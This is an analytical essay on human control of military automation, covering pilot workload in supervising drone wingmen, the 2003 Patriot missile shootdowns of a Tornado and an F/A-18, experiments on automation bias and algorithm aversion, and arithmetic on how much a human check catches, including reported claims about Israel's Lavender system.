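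Julie Adams, who works on those evaluations at Oregon State, doubts that the number of machines matters most. In swarm trials that IEEE Spectrum reported, commanders became overloaded most often when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were ready. Her finding helps explain why the civilian figures are higher. Inspection drones can follow a planned route around a building, whereas an enemy pilot tries to force new decisions on the other side.

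It also suggests counting decisions, not just drones. Suppose each drone requires one lethal decision every two minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds to consider properly. Four drones would then take up 40 seconds of every minute, close to the 70 per cent limit, and eight would need 80 seconds per minute. If the drones only carried jammers and required no lethal decisions, the same pilot might manage all eight.

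### A time budget for an air fight

Suppose two jets 54 kilometres apart fly towards each other at 270 metres a second each, a little below the speed of sound. They close at 540 metres a second, so they meet in 100 seconds. If one pilot has to make four decisions in that time, such as whether each of four drones may fire, the pilot has an average of 25 seconds for each.

A radar that detected the enemy at twice the distance would double the time available, but wanting to fire well before the two jets meet would shorten it. If the pilot had to make all four decisions in the first 50 seconds, each would get 12.5 seconds, including any time spent flying. Hurault's aircrew used nearly eight seconds on one question about where a target lay. Requests may also arrive together. If all four came at the start and the pilot spent the full 25 seconds on each, the last would wait 75 seconds, and by then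 the jets would be 13.5 kilometres apart.

The same arithmetic can test the proposed ratios. If each drone takes 15 seconds of interaction and ten of waiting, a pilot can supervise three drones that can each be left alone for 50 seconds. To supervise eight, the pilot would have to leave each alone for 175 seconds, which is longer than the whole encounter. At 25 seconds per drone, the pilot would reach only four of the eight before the jets met. The other four could not fire if they had to wait for individual approval, so they would contribute little except as sensors, jammers or decoys. That gives commanders a reason to let one approval cover several targets, or to give approval before the fight begins.

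On this evidence, three drones per fighter looks possible, at least in a slow engagement, but eight looks possible only if most of them rarely need a decision about lethal force.

The Air Force hasn't solved the problem either. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey told I/ITSEC, a military simulation and training conference, that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. He was speaking about operators in general, but he also said of CCAs that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", as Trevithick reports. His office oversees both the buying and testing of Air Force equipment, so his warning is hard to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration.

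Cropsey wants the lethal decision to become "largely intuitive" for the person in the battle, which would save time. Experienced pilots do make good decisions quickly, but their intuition comes from situations they have seen often and in which they later found out whether they were right. A new pilot–drone team has little of that experience, so a pilot who intuitively approves a target that only the drone's sensors have seen may just be trusting the label it was given. Cropsey also spoke of making decisions "faster, better, more lethal", but making them faster can make them worse.

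### Why more autonomy doesn't settle it

A force could give the drones more autonomy so that they needed the pilot's help less often. This would increase neglect time and therefore fan-out, and a pilot whose drones needed help once every ten minutes would have attention to spare. But the pilot would not have followed the events that led to a drone's request to fire. The pilot might not know why the drone had flown there or which other aircraft it had passed, and would have perhaps 25 seconds to find out. A pilot who had directed the drone closely would know these things, but could not have directed four drones that closely.

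Cummings and Mitchell tested part of this trade-off by giving their participants four versions of the mission software:

1. The first listed each drone's schedule in a table.
2. The second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
3. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them.
4. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

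Operators spent less time on each intervention with the third and fourth versions. The third still did badly when plans changed often, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The fourth did better, so autonomy relieved the operators. But its predicted fan-out was 36 per cent lower once the waits were included, because operators failed to notice problems even when the software did most of the work. Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness can fall when people have too little to do as well as when they have too much.

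With the fourth version, the weapon also fires if the operator overlooks a request, whereas a drone that needed approval would have held its fire. Fan-out doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures how well the machines keep working. An air force that chose its software for the highest fan-out could therefore move its pilots from in the loop to on the loop and record the change as an improvement.

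### Better displays or a second person

In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) describes two ways fighter designers have relieved overloaded pilots. Engineers designing the F-4 feared that one pilot could not fly the aircraft, run its radar and fire its missiles at once, so they added a second cockpit for another crew member. When the Air Force replaced the F-4 with the F-15, better displays and computers let it return to a single pilot. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, wants designers to take the same care over the workload that drones create. This history is reason for optimism about interfaces, but the F-15's designers had to make only one aircraft easier to operate.

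Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University to monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. In some trials they wore a vest that vibrated on the side the danger was coming from. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload no higher. Touch seems to convey a warning without giving people more to look at, which would suit a pilot already watching several displays.

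Each participant in the vest experiment watched one vehicle, so it doesn't show that a vest would let anyone supervise more of them. Participants also rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such ratings were tied more closely to people's confidence than to what they knew. The vest may therefore have made its wearers more confident without making them better informed. Hurault and colleagues have stronger evidence for training, because they counted errors.

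A second crew member would take over the drones while the first flew, which could recover the seconds that flying takes from the time budget. Flight tests have not yet shown how much this helps. Aviation News' *F-15E and F-16C Fighters Successfully Control Four XQ-58A Drones* (2025) reports a trial in Florida in which a two-seat F-15E and an F-16C, normally flown by one person, each controlled two drones. Since both fighters controlled the same number, the trial doesn't show whether the larger crew could have handled more. In a Navy simulator, F-35 pilots have directed several CCAs at once from a tablet, according to Defense News' *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (2026). But sending orders to several drones is the easier part of the job, and a fair test would also count how often the pilots approved the wrong target.

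Pilots supervising the first American CCAs will have no second crew member aboard, because the F-22 and F-35 are single-seat aircraft. Any second person would have to sit on the ground or in another aircraft, as the E-7A operator did at Woomera, and could help only while the radio link held.

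## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

A pilot who sends drones far ahead will sometimes have to approve an attack on an aircraft that only a machine has examined. Crews of the Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, were in that position during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They had authority over firing but relied on a computer to identify what their radar had found. The computer was wrong at least twice, and Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total.

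A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky, a computer classifies each track, and operators in a control station see it as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

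Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, as describing "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". But a person who can only override the system is on the loop, so the phrase makes the automatic mode sound more subject to human control than it is.

Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much lower airspace, which is full of aircraft. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that the automatic mode is almost all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

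Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot was not assigned to engage aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply.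 The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The software already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile, so a crew that treated it as separate confirmation of the missile symbol was counting the same evidence twice. Programmers had based the criteria, which also included the flight profile, on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they were far too broad for the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them.

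The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. The crew lacked the wider air picture that would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado, and the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

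Accounts of the operating mode are harder to reconcile. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody approved the shot, but its summary does not name the mode. Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. In that mode the system fires unless the crew stops it, so a person could have prevented the launch under either account.

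The crew's instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The board judged that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could have died while waiting.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

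### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Commanders looked for a way to check again before each launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

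On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for that battery and the troops it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile. The summary does not include how long the crews had to decide.

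According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes instead that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries under the centre's command were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired.

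Hawley adds that there was no ballistic missile. Electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. As the Patriot interceptor neared where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected the F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The second battery's report, which the operators took as independent confirmation, may therefore have been another product of the same fault.

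An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to justify destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

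The two shootdowns failed the conditions of control in different ways:

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Failed: a wrong symbol and no wider air picture | Failed: a false track that a second battery seemed to confirm |
| Time and attention | About a minute, with training that discouraged delay | Unknown, but the two batteries' reports came seconds apart |
| Power to refuse | Present, though the crew had learned to trust the system | Present until the launchers were made ready; afterwards only an abort remained |
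| Faithful execution | The missile hit the object the crew had engaged | Failed on Hawley's account: an order to prepare caused a launch |
| A responsible person | Weak: the crew followed rules and software that others had written | Weak: the director misunderstood what the order would do |

### Why most alarms can be false

The same software had performed well against real missiles. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile.

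When friendly aircraft are so much more common, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a system detects 99 per cent of hostile missiles and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft for one. With *N* friendly tracks for each hostile one, a false alarm rate *f* and a detection rate *d*, the share of alarms that are friendly aircraft is

*Nf* / (*Nf* + *d*).

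For *N* = 4,000, the system raises four false alarms for every 0.99 real ones, so about 80 per cent of its alarms (4/4.99) are for friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only that the system misidentifies one friendly aircraft in a thousand may well think that an alarm is almost certainly right.

In a heavy missile attack, with as many missiles as friendly aircraft in the sky, 99.9 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct, and a crew that hesitated would put lives at risk. The Board said that the Patriot crews' largely automatic procedure and their training to trust the software suited such an attack but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

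The formula also shows why the second battery's report was so persuasive. If two systems with these error rates made independent mistakes, both would mislabel the same friendly aircraft once in a million cases. Friendly aircraft would then cause 0.4 per cent of double alarms, and firing would be reasonable. If a single fault caused both errors, friendly aircraft would still account for 80 per cent of double alarms.

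These error rates are invented, and the Board's ratio compares missiles with flights, not with radar tracks. A single flight could appear on many of the coalition's 60 or so Patriot radars, and the Board estimated that there could have been millions of these observations. Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in about 20,000. That rate is far below 0.1 per cent, yet two of the 11 targets Patriots fired at were friendly.

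There must have been more false alarms than mistaken shots, because not every alarm leads to a launch. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on the radars as incoming missiles. Without a count of those cases, nobody outside the programme can work out how often the crews rejected a false alarm.

### Hawley's findings on crews

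General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, described crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how they could be alert at the right moment. His question led to a study by Hawley's laboratory.

People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, because staying alert for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work. Hawley also found that operators who have stopped performing a task themselves lose touch with the situation. They notice problems later and take longer to regain control, so the Patriot crews had to spend part of the one minute they had working out what was going on.

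Training could have prepared the crews for this, but the Army had cut it. Hawley traces the decision to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots in automatic mode fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. Analysts still dispute how many they hit, but the Army gained great faith in the system and reduced the training and experience of its crews. The remaining training relied on rote drills. Hawley wanted "tough cases" that would teach operators when the software was likely to be wrong.

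He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the crew's formal authority. US rules already required "positive human control" of such systems. In his experience, developers and commanders considered this requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

Hawley had an interest in being proved right, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. But the warning also makes him more credible, since it came 11 years before the shootdowns. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

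Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. He puts more weight on how the Army buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and soldiers tried it only when changes had become slow and expensive. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, this was a failure of tracing.

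Ding's argument is strongest for the F/A-18, where the evidence was false. He probably understates what training could have done in the Tornado case. The crew only needed to wait a little longer, not identify the aircraft, and a crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited. Even then, they would have had to risk their own lives because they doubted the software.

### The changes and their effect

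After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and no Patriot fired again. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but it was never tested in a missile attack. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

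The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

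The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, updated the software and displays, and accepted that the system could be wrong. Its instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 in their teaching and train students to question a classification. But by 2017 the Army had not lengthened the courses much, and Hawley reports that crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

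There is no published figure for how much these measures have reduced mistaken identifications. Hawley's evidence is mixed at best, since mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for. The base-rate problem also makes the system hard to test, because a trial with a few targets and no friendly traffic would hide it. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said a battalion-level evaluation required simulators with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

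In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, though all six aircrew survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. But sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect a Kuwaiti fighter, so the incident can't yet count as evidence about Patriot.

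In a better-documented case, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The jet's crew ejected, and a second missile narrowly missed another jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to one account of their findings, cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The ship's radar and missiles were different from the Patriot's, but its crew also had to decide quickly with poor means of recognising friendly aircraft.

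### How far the comparison with drones goes

A pilot with teamed drones will depend on a machine's classification, as the Patriot crew did. The pilot will have less time, perhaps 25 seconds per decision in the earlier air combat example, compared with the one minute the crew had to decide on the Tornado. The pilot will also have to fly an aircraft while deciding, which the Patriot crews did not.

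The order to ready the launchers had one effect in semi-automatic mode and another in automatic mode, and the director didn't have the mode in mind when giving it. If a drone such as a Collaborative Combat Aircraft could accept both single approvals and standing permission to attack within set limits, "patrol this area" could likewise be an order to search or permission to kill. The cockpit display would have to show which one applied before the pilot gave the order.

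More operator control would not prevent every mistake of this kind. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In one reconstruction that Ding describes, the software gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy jet landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they got the jet's data. A similar swap in a drone's software could apply General Kunkel's "die" order to the wrong aircraft.

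The largest difference is that Patriot was defending itself and the troops around it. Its crews believed a missile was about to hit them or the people they were protecting, which made waiting dangerous. US policy partly exempts defences against such attacks from its rules on autonomous weapons. A drone patrolling far ahead of its pilot has nobody aboard, so holding fire on an uncertain contact may risk only the drone. An air force can therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence before a launch, unless the contact threatens the pilot's own fighter.

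Drones should also provide a better sensor picture. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had its own radar and a weak radio connection, and could not move for a closer look. A drone can fly around an unidentified aircraft, and the fighter pilot can compare its data with the fighter's radar or with reports from an E-7A. But three drones that run the same classifier, or share a single track, may all make the same mistake. A display that reads "confirmed by three aircraft" would then mislead the pilot much as the second battery's report misled the command centre. The display would be more useful if it showed which aircraft had detected the target independently and which were only repeating another's classification.

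## Whether people reject wrong advice from a machine

A display that shows which aircraft independently found a target helps only if the pilot is willing to overrule the software. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as an airliner mislabelled as a bomber, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

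Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. Suppose a classifier labels 95 aircraft in 100 correctly and a pilot working alone labels 80 correctly. If the pilot can't tell which five of the classifier's labels are wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, and the five mistakes are the classifier's. Following a label becomes automation bias if the pilot had evidence against it, or could easily have got it, and did not use it, for example if the fighter's own radar could have shown the aircraft flying steadily along an airline route.

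Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission, because the person sees nothing to accept or reject. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who gives too much weight to one of several visible targets with a commander whose software never shows the alternatives. The essay blames the problem on military institutions that reward speed over deliberation. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that information that arrives quickly has already been checked by the machine. Both articles offer arguments without measurements. The experiments below mostly test errors of commission, so they reveal little about a pilot who never looks at the last track on a list.

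### Volunteers with an unreliable adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments that they presented to volunteers as drone warfare. In the first, 135 people from a university sample worked with a humanoid robot, which either stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults took part online. Each of the 12 rounds had four steps:

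1. Eight aerial images flashed past for 650 milliseconds each, every one with a symbol for enemies or for civilians.
2. One image came back without its symbol. The volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried, and gave a confidence rating.
3. The robot gave its own opinion. It disagreed in half the rounds, whether or not the volunteer was right.
4. The volunteer judged the image again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

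When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online group in 67.3 per cent. The students' first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

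The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, so making a cockpit display look less human would not solve the problem. More reassuringly, people were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they resisted advice to kill somewhat more than advice to hold fire.

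It is unclear how much of this was bias. The volunteers were unsure of their own memories, and the online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Nobody told the volunteers whether earlier answers had been right, so they could hardly have discovered that the advice was random. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with the average student in about four rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in six, a difference few people would notice. The experiments are good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine they believe is competent, but weaker evidence that people ignore proof that the machine is wrong.

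In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether knowing more about AI changes how far people rely on it. The study covered 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

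People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Beginners distrust the machine, people with some knowledge of it trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

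The data don't fully support that reading, because the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A person who switched often may have been gullible or may have been correcting mistakes. The expert end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. And the study compares people with different backgrounds, so it doesn't show that a short course on AI would make a particular pilot more trusting.

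### Cadets and serving soldiers

In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn repeated the aircraft task at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. It is a better test of automation bias than Holbrook's study because it counts errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to show that the advice was wrong.

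Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9 per cent of all trials compared with 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

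The study also reports that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure looks too high because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524). Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore gives better support for the conclusion that cadets resisted bad advice well than for the conclusion that they rejected good advice nearly half the time.

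The largest study of military personnel also found aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of real targeting software. Its abstract, as reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property). A Carnegie Endowment (2026) article by a researcher who ran an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reports that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers recommended them than when software did. The article probably describes the same study, so the two accounts shouldn't count as two findings. It adds that writers often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

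This result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers approve every software recommendation. But soldiers who are reluctant to approve recommendations aren't necessarily good at spotting errors. An officer who rejects every third recommendation, good or bad, is averse to the algorithm but no better than it at telling a fighter from a civilian. The preference for human intelligence is also dangerous, since people supplied the false picture in Uruzgan.

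*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines a longer working relationship, in which 62 US cadets spent three months of command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About half changed their answer when the assistant recommended minimising total deaths (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the same assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The choice had no factually correct answer, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. It suggests that a machine's advice can influence people about as much as a colleague's, and that replacing the machine with a human adviser would not make people harder to sway.

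The newer studies limit Holbrook's finding but don't contradict it. People defer heavily to a machine when they have only a faint memory to compare with its advice, and much less when they can check the evidence themselves. Even a highly trained pilot who sees a drone's label but no picture is closer to Holbrook's volunteers in this respect.

### How far volunteers stand in for pilots

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that ordinary people and soldiers should be equally good at matching aircraft shapes, but their later study undermines this argument. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the cadets scored 77 per cent, while the comparison group from the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People in that group therefore had little to lose by taking advice. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores,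 but the cadets took part three years after the public group, when more people had used AI, so military training may not explain the whole difference.

Pilots differ from both groups, and some of the differences make automation bias more likely. They have years of experience, know their sensors, and learn in debriefs which of their judgements were wrong. But they decide under a workload that a 12-minute survey doesn't reproduce, and their software will usually be right. The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, while a drone's classifier might be wrong once in 20 or once in 1,000 cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A pilot who has seen 500 correct labels in a row may check the next one less carefully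 than a volunteer who has seen six.

Civilian experiments can therefore show that a tendency exists and what strengthens or weakens it, but not how often fighter pilots would approve a wrong shot. The West Point cadets are a closer match, but they were volunteers in a mandatory course, not aircrew, and the Israeli participants judged planned strikes rather than aircraft in a fight.

### What a human check adds

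The value of a human check depends on how many errors the person catches and how many good recommendations the person refuses. Suppose software recommends 100 attacks and five of the recommendations are wrong. Without a check, all five wrongful attacks go ahead. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors stops four of them, while one who catches 20 per cent stops only one, although in both cases a person has approved every attack that goes ahead.

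Reviewers also refuse correct recommendations. The table adds this second kind of mistake.

| Reviewer | Wrong attacks approved | Correct attacks refused | Wrong share of approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Catches 80%, refuses no correct ones | 1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Catches 20%, refuses no correct ones | 4 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Catches 80%, refuses 10% of correct ones | 1 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
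| Catches 20%, refuses 10% of correct ones | 4 | 9.5 | 4.5% |
| Catches 20%, refuses 20% of correct ones | 4 | 19 | 5.0% |

The last reviewer refuses a fifth of everything and has no effect on accuracy. The force attacks less often, but each attack is as likely to be wrong as it would have been with no reviewer. In general, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *r* the share of correct recommendations refused, the wrong share of approved attacks is

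*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)].

This is lower than *w* only when *c* is greater than *r*. Aversion alone raises both *c* and *r*, so a study has to measure both to show that people are good reviewers.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on the stakes. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and refuses 10 per cent of correct recommendations blocks 9.5 good attacks for every four bad ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful attack does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a missed one. For the reviewer who catches 20 per cent of errors, the threshold is 9.5 times. An air force could reasonably accept either ratio to avoid killing civilians, but a Patriot crew under missile attack could not.

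Software also increases the number of recommendations each person handles. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003, using the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's promise of March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and his claim that AI can reduce work from hours or days to seconds. The promise covers who approves an attack but not how many errors that person catches. If each reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations with the same 5 per cent error rate, the better reviewer lets ten wrongful attacks through and the worse one 40.

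### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about hurried approval in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The six said that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

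The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts used it to work on targets. They disagree about whether it proposed the targets and how closely anybody checked them. The 20-second figure comes from the unnamed officers' accounts. Six insiders are better evidence than one, but an outsider can't test their memories or find out how typical their units were. The denial comes from an institution with an obvious interest in the answer. Approval logs with times and reasons could settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

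In a footnote citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues judge that the claim about officers having only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They leave the wider controversy aside, so their footnote is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but doesn't refute it. Their explanation still leaves a problem, because when commanders accept less certain identifications, more wrong ones reach the officers who have to check them.

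If the unnamed officers were right, one person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. Checking only that the target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. If ten of 100 identifications were wrong and two of the ten were women, the check would remove those two and leave eight. The reviewer would catch 20 per cent of the errors, the same share as one of the reviewers in the table.

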